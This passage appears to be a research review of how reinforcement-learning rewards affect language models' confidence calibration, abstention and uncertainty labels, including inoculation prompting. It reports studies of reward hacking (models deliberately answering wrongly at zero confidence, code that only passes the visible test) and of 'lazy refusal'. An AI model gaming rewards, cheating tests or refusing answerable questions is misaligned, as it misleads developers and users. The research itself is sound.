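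During training on DeepScaleR, Qwen3-8B's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own responses, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a measure that counts only excess confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, largely because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen an improvement.

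After training, the confidence that the model stated in words exceeded its accuracy by less (0.363, down from 0.426), but it was also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Before training, the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 61% of the time. Afterwards it did so about 53% of the time, where 50% is chance. That loss matters for labeling guesses even when average confidence improves. All these tests were on mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether the same happens on factual questions such as birth years.

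### The same reward on factual questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of reward to factual questions. One version gave a point for a right answer and took one away for anything else, so it penalized abstaining as much as an error. The other took a point away only for errors and scored abstentions as zero. The table gives averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory.

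| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstentions scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstentions scored as zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Abstentions scored as errors | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Abstentions scored as zero | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

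Llama had abstained on 14.8% of the questions, and the first reward eliminated these abstentions. Right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2. Scoring abstentions as zero had the opposite effect, but Llama kept almost all of its right answers. Kang and colleagues had found the same contrast between their two rewards on trivia questions. Neither experiment tests whether behavior learned on another task transfers to these questions.

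Rewarding right answers can also teach a model specific falsehoods. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on trivia and on questions about stories and articles. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a response with a right answer could earn the full reward even if its reasoning contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona.

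The researchers extracted such statements from rewarded responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of the options. After the reward, the model chose the falsehood 4.8 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.2 points for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because a lone right response in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four right responses has an advantage of 1. On trivia questions, the models learned statements they had immediately retracted almost as well as those they had not retracted.

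When the options included "None of the above", the models chose it 7.2 points less often after the reward. There was no consistent change for falsehoods from outside the training set. In this test, the models became less willing to reject the statements that training had reinforced, but not less cautious in general. This is some evidence against a broad habit of guessing, though choosing from a list is quite different from answering freely.

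### Restoring abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that checked responses against retrieved documents. Training replaced between 20% and 50% of the wrong short answers with "I do not know" and preserved most of the right ones, presumably because an admission of ignorance contains no claim that the documents could contradict. By contrast, rewarding general quality as judged by a language model made invention more common in long responses. A developer who scores reconstructions of council notes might easily choose this second kind of reward.

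Adding unanswerable questions to training is a less reliable fix than Song and colleagues' results suggest. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports on models that answer questions by searching. When training started from scratch, the added questions led one model to refuse 52.2% of the time, which the paper calls lazy refusal. When the model had supervised fine-tuning first, it kept answering the unanswerable questions. A fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led to refusals 99.9% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, refusing earns more on average whenever the model would answer correctly less than 5% of the time, as an untrained search model easily might.

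Fixing this needn't make models much worse at mathematics, though. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on problems with missing premises did not hurt performance on hard competition problems and brought small gains at several levels of difficulty.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways to improve abstention on short factual questions. They either trained the answering model, Qwen3-14B, by reinforcement learning, or left it unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. Both systems received a confidence threshold $t$ with each question. A right answer scored $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention zero, so answering had a positive expected score only when the probability of being right exceeded $t$.

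They trained on TriviaQA and tested on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The table averages results over thresholds of 65% and 85% and includes the best of four reinforcement learning variants. The simple filter prompts the original model to classify its own answer as true or false, converts the result into a calibrated probability, and shows the answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold.

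| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

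On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The differences between the reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive because their direction varied across the three runs of each variant. On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. The trained models' caution carried over to NQ-Open, but they remained poor at choosing which questions to answer.

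The grading was somewhat too strict because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 that were right but marked wrong. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. Correcting those grades barely changed the main TriviaQA result.

An earlier phase of the same project included a model trained with correctness-only rewards. On separate test questions, with thresholds of 60% and 80%, it scored about 0.17 points per question lower on TriviaQA and 0.31 lower on NQ-Open than a version trained with the error penalty.

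Terven and colleagues also point out a difficulty with adding an error penalty late in training. If all eight sampled responses are answers, then at a threshold of 65%, right ones score 0.35 and wrong ones score −0.65. At 85%, they score 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is one point in both cases, and their algorithm uses only differences within the group, so the larger penalty changes nothing. A penalty can teach a model to abstain only if some of the samples are abstentions, so a model that has stopped abstaining may first need examples of abstention. This could also be why the smallest model in Song and colleagues' experiment hardly responded to the 10% mixture, since it almost never produced the refusals that would have earned a reward.

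### When the reward requires a label

These experiments rewarded attempts without requiring a label, whereas the training in question would require one. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to the council notes (three labeled reconstructions, three unlabeled ones and two refusals) and rewards only the labeled reconstructions. Each labeled reconstruction gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five responses gets −0.77. The update discourages refusing, as correctness-only training does, but it discourages leaving out the label just as much.

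We can therefore learn more from these results about how often models attempt an answer than about how often they label their guesses. Song and colleagues' models refused fewer factual questions after training with a reward that never favored refusing, and a reward for labeled reconstructions doesn't favor it either. But a model that carried over both the attempting and the labeling would answer the birth-year question with a labeled guess, and none of these experiments could have produced that outcome.

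The argument about confidence also applies only partly to reconstructions. It depends on a reward for being exactly right, which favors certainty, but a developer can reward a reconstruction for being vague where the notes are vague.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that is closer to rewarding labeled guesses. When a problem is missing a premise, the reward ranks asking for the premise highest, followed by answering conditionally and then abstaining, and it penalizes unsupported assumptions. For the race of unknown length, a conditional answer might be that the parents would pay $310 if the race is five kilometers long, which attempts the problem and states the assumption. Good results on mathematics problems like this wouldn't show how the model answers when asked for a birth year it doesn't know.

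Requiring labels might also fail to stop a model from memorizing details it made up. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, retracting a false statement did almost nothing to stop the model from remembering it, and a label is a weaker disclaimer than a retraction. If training rewards a reconstruction that includes a labeled guess that the bridge repair cost £2.4 million, the model may later give that figure without the label. This would affect only answers about that repair.

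## Whether a trained uncertainty label appears on new questions

If rewarding labeled reconstructions makes a model answer more factual questions whose answers it doesn't know, unlabeled falsehoods will increase unless the model also labels those answers. A model that labels its guesses about the council notes might still guess a birth year without a label, or attach one that has little to do with whether the year is right. Or it might label reliably in the format used in training, such as a percentage in a separate field, but not in ordinary prose. Experiments on trained labels have mostly measured how accurate a label is when the prompt asks for one.

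### Paying for an honest percentage

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which is already a kind of training on labeled guesses. The model gives an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2 .$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

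If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the stated confidence equals $p$, the true chance that the answer is right. Any other stated confidence lowers it by the square of the difference from $p$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

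| Chance of being right | Honest percentage | Stated as certain | "I don't know" at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |

Under RLCR, an honestly labeled attempt never scores below zero on average, and a non-answer at zero confidence scores exactly zero. The advantage is only 0.01 for a guess with a 10% chance of being right, but the reward never favors abstaining. RLCR should therefore raise the attempt rate while making the labels more accurate. It also labels every answer, so a plain "this is a guess" would not distinguish good answers from bad ones, but a percentage still can.

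The reward is closely related to the announced penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points at a confidence threshold of $t$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging this game over many thresholds gives a reward for honest confidence. RLCR's reward is what results from drawing $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$ and treating the model as having answered whenever $q$ exceeds $t$. A right answer then earns

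$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one loses

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q^2 .$$

So a single honest percentage can serve readers who differ in how much error they tolerate.

### How accurate the percentages were

MIT researchers used their RLCR method to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two of the paragraphs supplied with it. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to guess. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. In both experiments, they trained another copy with the ordinary reward for correctness and tested both copies on tasks outside the training data. These included SimpleQA and TriviaQA, whose questions the models had to answer from memory.

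Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA → six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 40 | 46 | 21 |
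| HotpotQA → SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 81 | 88 | 34 |
| HotpotQA → TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 37 | 38 | 6 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Mathematics → five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 45 | 49 | 25 |
| Mathematics → SimpleQA | 15.2% | 12.0% | 81 | 84 | 54 |
| Mathematics → TriviaQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 37 | 43 | 10 |

The rows for training on mathematics and testing on factual questions are the closest to the problem of spillover, because the training contained no factual questions. On TriviaQA, RLCR reduced the error from 37 points to 10. On the harder SimpleQA it was still 54 points. (The untrained model was already off by 81 points there, so most of the 84-point gap after ordinary mathematics training existed beforehand.)

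Training on mathematics made the model less confident about obscure facts, but its percentages barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it had given the right one the higher percentage about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA did so about 60% of the time. On TriviaQA, the figures were 67% for the mathematics model and 73% for the HotpotQA model.

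One SimpleQA question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the ordinary reward answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model wrote in its reasoning that it would need to look up the winner, then answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, adding that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography. The 25% is a useful label for a guess, but the model had no real candidate, and under OpenAI's Model Spec "I don't know" would be a better answer.

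Other groups have found similar improvements in calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward algebraically equivalent to RLCR's on factual reasoning tasks. Calibration error fell from 38 points to 5, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight other sets of questions, most of them factual. The average calibration error was 47 points before training, 52 after ordinary training and 31 after RLCR.

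It is less clear whether the better labels reduce accuracy. In theory they shouldn't, and Wang and colleagues' RLCR model was slightly more accurate on mathematics than the ordinary one. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also used Qwen3-8B, found that RLCR lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2% on mathematics and from 58.1% to 55.3% on programming.

### Every test asked for the label

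*Beyond Binary Rewards* asked for a confidence figure in every test. The RLCR models received the same system prompt as in training, which told them to put a number between 0 and 1 in a marked field, and training had rewarded them for filling it in. To get a number from the models without RLCR training, the researchers added the beginning of a sentence about confidence for the model to complete. The label rate was therefore close to 100% by design.

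The most important case here is a question that doesn't request a confidence estimate, since someone who asks an assistant about the Jerlov Award doesn't usually ask for a percentage. The RLCR model might write "possibly David Schiedek", or it might give only the name. The reward doesn't determine which, because its formula needs a value of $q$ and gives no score to a response without one. If the model learned the label as part of the requested format, removing the request could turn a labeled guess into an unlabeled one while the model's internal estimate stays the same.

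The researchers also told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty and give only its reasoning, answer and confidence. Calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points on HotpotQA and from 21 to 26 on the other datasets, still far lower than with ordinary training. So the model's stated confidence doesn't depend much on first writing out its doubts.

An output habit can also spread from mathematics to other subjects. The researchers gave one model a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples before training it with RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. They found that in its responses the model often worked out the right answer and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. When they added a warning to the prompt not to do this on non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

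This was a kind of spillover, since training on one type of task changed the form of the answers on another. A labeling habit might spread in the same way, which would help. But the prompt still specified the answer field on the new questions, so the model had an obvious cue to use the trained form. One sentence also largely suppressed that form, which suggests that such habits are sensitive to the prompt.

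### Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

A small change to the reward can make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer wants better labels and multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight $k$. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,(1-k+kp),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, that threshold is 50%. A model that gives 1846 a 10% chance and reports it honestly loses 0.08 points on average. If it answers "1066" with 0% confidence, it is certain to be wrong about a Victorian schoolteacher, its confidence is perfectly accurate, and it loses nothing.

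Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. RLCR avoids it because its weight is 1. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty creates the same problem when the chance of being right is below about 65%. Without a reward for right answers, a model scores best by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence, and models trained this way had accuracies near zero.

Tan and colleagues tested several such rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows accuracy on questions like those in the HotpotQA experiment, some of which come without the paragraphs needed to answer them.

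| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On one collection of mathematics problems, doubling it reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and on another it made almost no difference. The MIT researchers had also trained a model with the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA without signs of the problem. Tan and colleagues do not explain what determines when it occurs.

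Some of the models' deliberate failures were answers of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a birth-year question, that is an abstention and often the best response. The weight $k$ could even set the abstention threshold, since $k = 4$ would make a model withhold answers when its confidence is below 75%. But this reward gives "Unknown" and a deliberately wrong year such as "1066" the same score of zero, so a developer who wants abstentions would have to score them above deliberate errors. Otherwise, if the label went missing, the user would receive a year that the model had chosen because it was wrong.

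The choice of reward also affects whether labels express too much or too little confidence. Tan and colleagues designed reward functions that don't reward wrong answers but penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction expected from theory. Underconfidence is the safer error for limiting unlabeled falsehoods, but their most cautious reward reduced accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics collection from 53% to 33%.

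### Percentages that hardly change

A reward for honest confidence can only teach a model to use percentages that it already sometimes states. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%. Confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

They explain why training has trouble changing this with a simple calculation. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's internal score $\eta_i$ for value $i$ is

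$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the model's guess about the schoolteacher has a 10% chance of being right, and it states "90%" in 99 responses out of 100 and "10%" in the other. The Brier penalty averages 0.73 for "90%" and 0.09 for "10%". Despite this large difference, training pushes the model only weakly toward "10%", because the push is the answer's frequency times its improvement over the average penalty, 0.01 × 0.63, or about 0.006. If the model used the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.16, about 25 times as large. In a group of eight sampled responses, "10%" would appear only about 8% of the time. It is difficult for the same reason to train a model to abstain again once it has stopped.

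When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It mostly shifted between a few values it used often until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Fan and colleagues measured the same concentration by calculating the effective number of different confidence values a model outputs. If a model outputs 90% half the time and 95% the other half, that number is two. It was always below ten for the untrained, ordinary and RLCR models.

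The original RLCR model did better. Its confidences on HotpotQA covered the whole range, and many were between 40% and 80%. This may be partly because missing paragraphs so often made low confidence appropriate. The starting model probably matters too. When the MIT researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, which the other two groups used, RLCR reduced calibration error only from 34 points to 23.

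A few confidence values can be enough for labeling guesses, because the model only has to choose between a plain answer and "this is a guess." But if right and wrong answers have the same value, a threshold for adding the label will put it on both or neither.

To address this, Wang and colleagues add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response was right, or 0% if it was wrong. They then train on equal numbers of responses at every target value. The model learns the confidence figure from all of these responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so the training doesn't reinforce its mistakes. With this added step, RLCR's calibration error on the mostly factual sets fell from 31 points to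 18. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose only from 69% to 71%.

Fan and colleagues measure a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a percentage. This gave hundreds of usable thresholds, compared with 12 to 15 for RLCR, and better calibration in mathematics and programming, the only subjects they tested. The reader doesn't see the confidence figure, so software would have to turn it into a label. That label would appear whether or not the model had learned to write one, but it would still have to be accurate on factual questions.

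### Markers in the reasoning

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to produce an uncertainty marker while reasoning. During training, they instructed it to use the marker whenever it was unsure of a fact and to finish with an answer line. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned 0 with one. The model also lost points for using the marker more than twice.

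An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $5p - 2(1-p)$ on average without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. Including the marker is better when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. As with RLCR, a labeled attempt never has a negative expected score, so the reward never favors abstaining.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with an uncertainty marker rose from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after. The other 41.3% had no marker, even though the reward penalized unmarked wrong answers. Accuracy after training was 28.5%, so the model gave roughly 30 unmarked wrong answers per 100 questions. It gave about 51 before training, but that count includes responses that never reached an answer line. Only 59% of responses had an answer line before training, while nearly all did afterwards. Among responses with an answer line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29%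 after, so the apparent gain in overall accuracy may be mostly due to more responses reaching an answer line.

The missing-marker rate depended heavily on the questions. In another evaluation, Guo and colleagues combined the marker with a small classifier that used the model's internal state where the marker first appeared to determine whether to search for documents. This system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to the search step, so the marker must have been present in at least that many. Of the responses it sent, 83% were wrong, so the system wasn't flagging everything. It is harder to tell how much of that selectivity came from the marker rather than the classifier.

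These markers can appear anywhere in the response, including near the beginning, and are meant for a program that can step in before the model commits to an answer. If an application hides the reasoning and displays only the answer line, the user sees a birth year that the model marked as doubtful without the marker, much as with the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. A developer would have to score the label in the final answer, where the user needs it.

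### From percentages to words

People who ask for a birth year normally expect "probably" or "I'm not certain" rather than a percentage. Wang and colleagues trained models to express confidence in several formats, including the words "low", "medium" and "high". The table shows results on the mostly factual sets, first for RLCR alone and then for RLCR with the preparatory fine-tuning. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher label than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

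| Format | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 24 → 20 | 64% → 68% |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 26 → 17 | 67% → 69% |
| Percentage | 33 → 18 | 69% → 71% |

The words carried a little less information than the percentages, as expected with only three levels. The difference is small enough that a developer could reasonably choose words for readability. Ranking is a fairer comparison than calibration error, because calculating calibration error requires deciding what percentage "medium" stands for.

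The prompt still asked for one of three labels, which a program could read. A "probably" in the middle of a sentence is harder to score, because models hedge in many ways and the same word can cover very different chances. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes an approach by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that avoids this problem. A second model acts as a listener, and the reward for an answer depends on how confident the listener judges the speaker to be. A developer could apply such a reward to ordinary prose, where any wording that leaves the listener suitably doubtful would count as a label. Tan and colleagues report that this method also encouraged abstention when the model was unsure.

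Wang and colleagues trained each format separately, so their results don't show whether a model that learned percentages would also choose its words more carefully. The closest test of this is in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which compares RLCR with a reward for abstaining. The researchers trained a model on HotpotQA with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. They then told it never to abstain and measured the confidence it stated in its answers, so a model that had learned to express uncertainty by abstaining had to express it another way.

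| Training on HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | Right answer ranked higher, HotpotQA | Right answer ranked higher, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 37 | 46 | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for abstaining | 31 | 35 | 61% | 59% |
| RLCR | 3 | 21 | 69% | 68% |

About half of RLCR's advantage in ranking answers remained after the format changed, but less than half of its advantage in calibration did. The model had apparently become better at distinguishing doubtful answers without learning what percentage to attach to them. This is moderately encouraging, because a plain label depends more on the ranking than on exact figures. But the researchers again obtained a confidence for every answer, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have given one unprompted.

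The internal effects of training suggest that percentages might generalize to new questions more widely than markers. Guo and colleagues compared their models' internal states before and after training. Learning to state a percentage left these states largely unchanged and sharpened an existing distinction between confident and doubtful answers. Learning to use the marker changed the later layers much more. Luo and colleagues had found that a signal already present in a model held up on new data far better than one that fine-tuning had added. Guo and colleagues' analysis doesn't test whether percentages generalize more widely.

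Training on approximate tasks would require a larger change than any of these. A model that learned to label rebuilt council notes, where one label naturally covers the whole passage, would have to label a single fact, such as a birth year, in a reply that may be only one sentence long. It could learn to add a label after long reconstructions without learning to check its confidence in each detail, and a short factual answer would have no obvious place for that label.

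## Whether guessing trained on request stays limited to such requests

Asking a model for the "best reconstruction" of a paragraph invites it to guess. Training on such requests might teach the model to guess only when invited, or to guess in general. An open rubric can also invite a guess, but the experiments with open rubrics involved no training.

Research on *inoculation prompting* tests whether an instruction in the training prompt limits what the model learns. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behavior, so that the model shows the behavior less once they remove the instruction. Most of these experiments concern code, languages or harmful advice, so their results may not apply to factual guessing.

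### Asking for the behavior during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems, half with solutions in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards the model answered unrelated English requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% of the time. In another run, the researchers used the same solutions but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example. When tested without the instruction, this model never answered in Spanish and reliably answered in French.

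A training set of reconstructions and factual questions would have a similar structure. Only the reconstructions would come with a request that explains the guessing.

In a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on cheating in programming tasks. Each task consisted of a problem and one test that the code had to pass. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small base model, on solutions that returned the output expected in that test and so failed on other inputs. With inoculation, each training prompt also included an instruction to write code that worked only for the given test. After training, they removed this instruction and checked the model's new solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

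Inoculated models cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than models trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. When half the training solutions were correct, it did so with all four. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

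### Why the instruction limits what the model learns

Both groups propose roughly the same mechanism, which is that fine-tuning changes a model most when the model gave the target response a low probability. When a user asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training on it does little to make the model more likely to speak Spanish in general.

An instruction given during training helps limit a behavior to similar requests only if the model understands the instruction as a reason for the behavior. To reduce the side effects of training on insecure code, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues told the model that its code often had a subtle error. That helped, but telling it only that users often ask for code did not. They also taught a small model to answer in Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob." In a second round of training, "You are Bob" limited the behavior about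 as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters.

Wichers and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Applied to guessing, with $a$ for the attempt rate, it is

$$a_{\text{after}} = a_{\text{plain}} + k\,(a^{*} - a_{\text{invited}}).$$

Before training, the model attempts a share $a_{\text{plain}}$ of plain questions and a share $a_{\text{invited}}$ of questions that invite a guess. Training with the invitation pushes its attempt rate on those questions toward $a^{*}$, and a share $k$ of the resulting change carries over to plain questions. After training, the model attempts a share $a_{\text{after}}$ of plain questions.

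The table applies the formula to GPT-5-mini. The model's attempt rates come from the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, except in the middle row, which is a made-up case. I set $k$ to 1 and $a^{*}$ to 100%, as if a developer rewarded every attempt.

| Invitation in the training prompts | Attempts before training, with that prompt | Predicted attempts on plain questions after training |
|---|---|---|
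| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Weak | 60% | 76.8% |
| "Make your best guess" | 98.5% | 38.3% |

When a prompt strongly invites the rewarded behavior, the model already does almost all of it, so training changes little. Wichers and colleagues measured $k$ for eight traits of writing style, such as brevity and skepticism, and found it consistently close to 1. But they defined $k$ for training and testing on the same kind of task. Here, guessing would have to spread from reconstructions to factual questions, and the value of $k$ for that is unknown.

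The formula implies that instructions that elicit a behavior more strongly before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing how strongly each instruction elicited the unwanted behavior with how well the model behaved after training with that instruction. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating by another model (Mixtral), 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The comparisons included some neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions.

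In the programming experiment, none of the four instructions made the base model cheat before training. The formula therefore predicts no protection, but all four reduced cheating. The model may have learned during training to associate cheating with the instruction. If so, inoculation can work in two ways, by leaving the model less to learn or by tying what it learns to the instruction. The difference matters for guessing because a behavior tied to an instruction can return when a prompt resembles that instruction.

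### If the model refuses even when invited

A developer would train on approximate tasks because the model refuses some of them. If the model still makes few attempts when the user says that a rough reconstruction is fine, the formula predicts that this invitation will give little protection. GPT-5-mini's response to "make your best guess" suggests that a clear invitation is often enough to get an attempt, but that evidence comes from short factual questions.

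In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three cases where instructions failed to elicit the unwanted trait. One model couldn't write in a cipher, another refused to produce hate speech, and the third was a base model that didn't reliably follow instructions to flatter users. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases.

Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the main data. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less toward learning it. Before deployment they discard the first adapter and keep the second. All three versions of this method worked well on the hard-to-elicit traits.

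The advantage was less certain over all nine of their test cases. On average, the adapters gave the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much the adapters improved on prompting. The simplest version suppressed more of the unwanted trait than prompting did, but kept less of the wanted one.

Adapters also fit approximate tasks poorly, because developers want the model to keep guessing when users ask for a reconstruction. If the guessing came from an adapter, discarding it might bring the refusals back.

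O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added an invented token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing it as the sign of a special mode in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it was in this mode, which was meant to explain the advice. When tested without the token, the 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same system prompt but had never seen the documents.

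The new method reduced risky advice less than ordinary inoculation prompting did, and it didn't work reliably in larger and smaller models from the same family. A developer who adds a tag such as "reconstruction mode" to training prompts therefore shouldn't expect it to limit guessing unless the model has already learned what the tag means. A plain request for an approximate version probably works at least as well.

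### Asking for a guess and asking for a label

These experiments vary what the user or developer asks for. They don't test whether a label in the response has a similar effect. A request for a reconstruction comes before the answer and permits guessing, whereas a label such as "this is a guess" is part of the answer that training rewards. A model can also label a birth year as uncertain when nobody invited a guess, or give an invited guess without labeling it.

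The inoculation results suggest that a developer should treat guessing and labeling differently, because guessing should stay limited to requests that invite it, while labels should appear wherever the model is unsure. If the training request also says "mark anything you are guessing", a model that follows instructions well will label nearly every guess before training begins. The reward is then unlikely to strengthen labeling much in general, so labels may not appear on questions that don't ask for them.

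Suppose a model labels half its guesses by default and 95% when told to, and the reward pushes the label rate toward 100%. If $k$ is 1, training with the instruction raises the label rate on other questions by only 5 percentage points. If the training request instead invites a guess without mentioning labels, and the model still labels half its guesses, training raises the rate on other questions by 50 points. This suggests asking only for a guess during training and rewarding the model when it labels the guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used confidence rewards but asked for a percentage in every training prompt.

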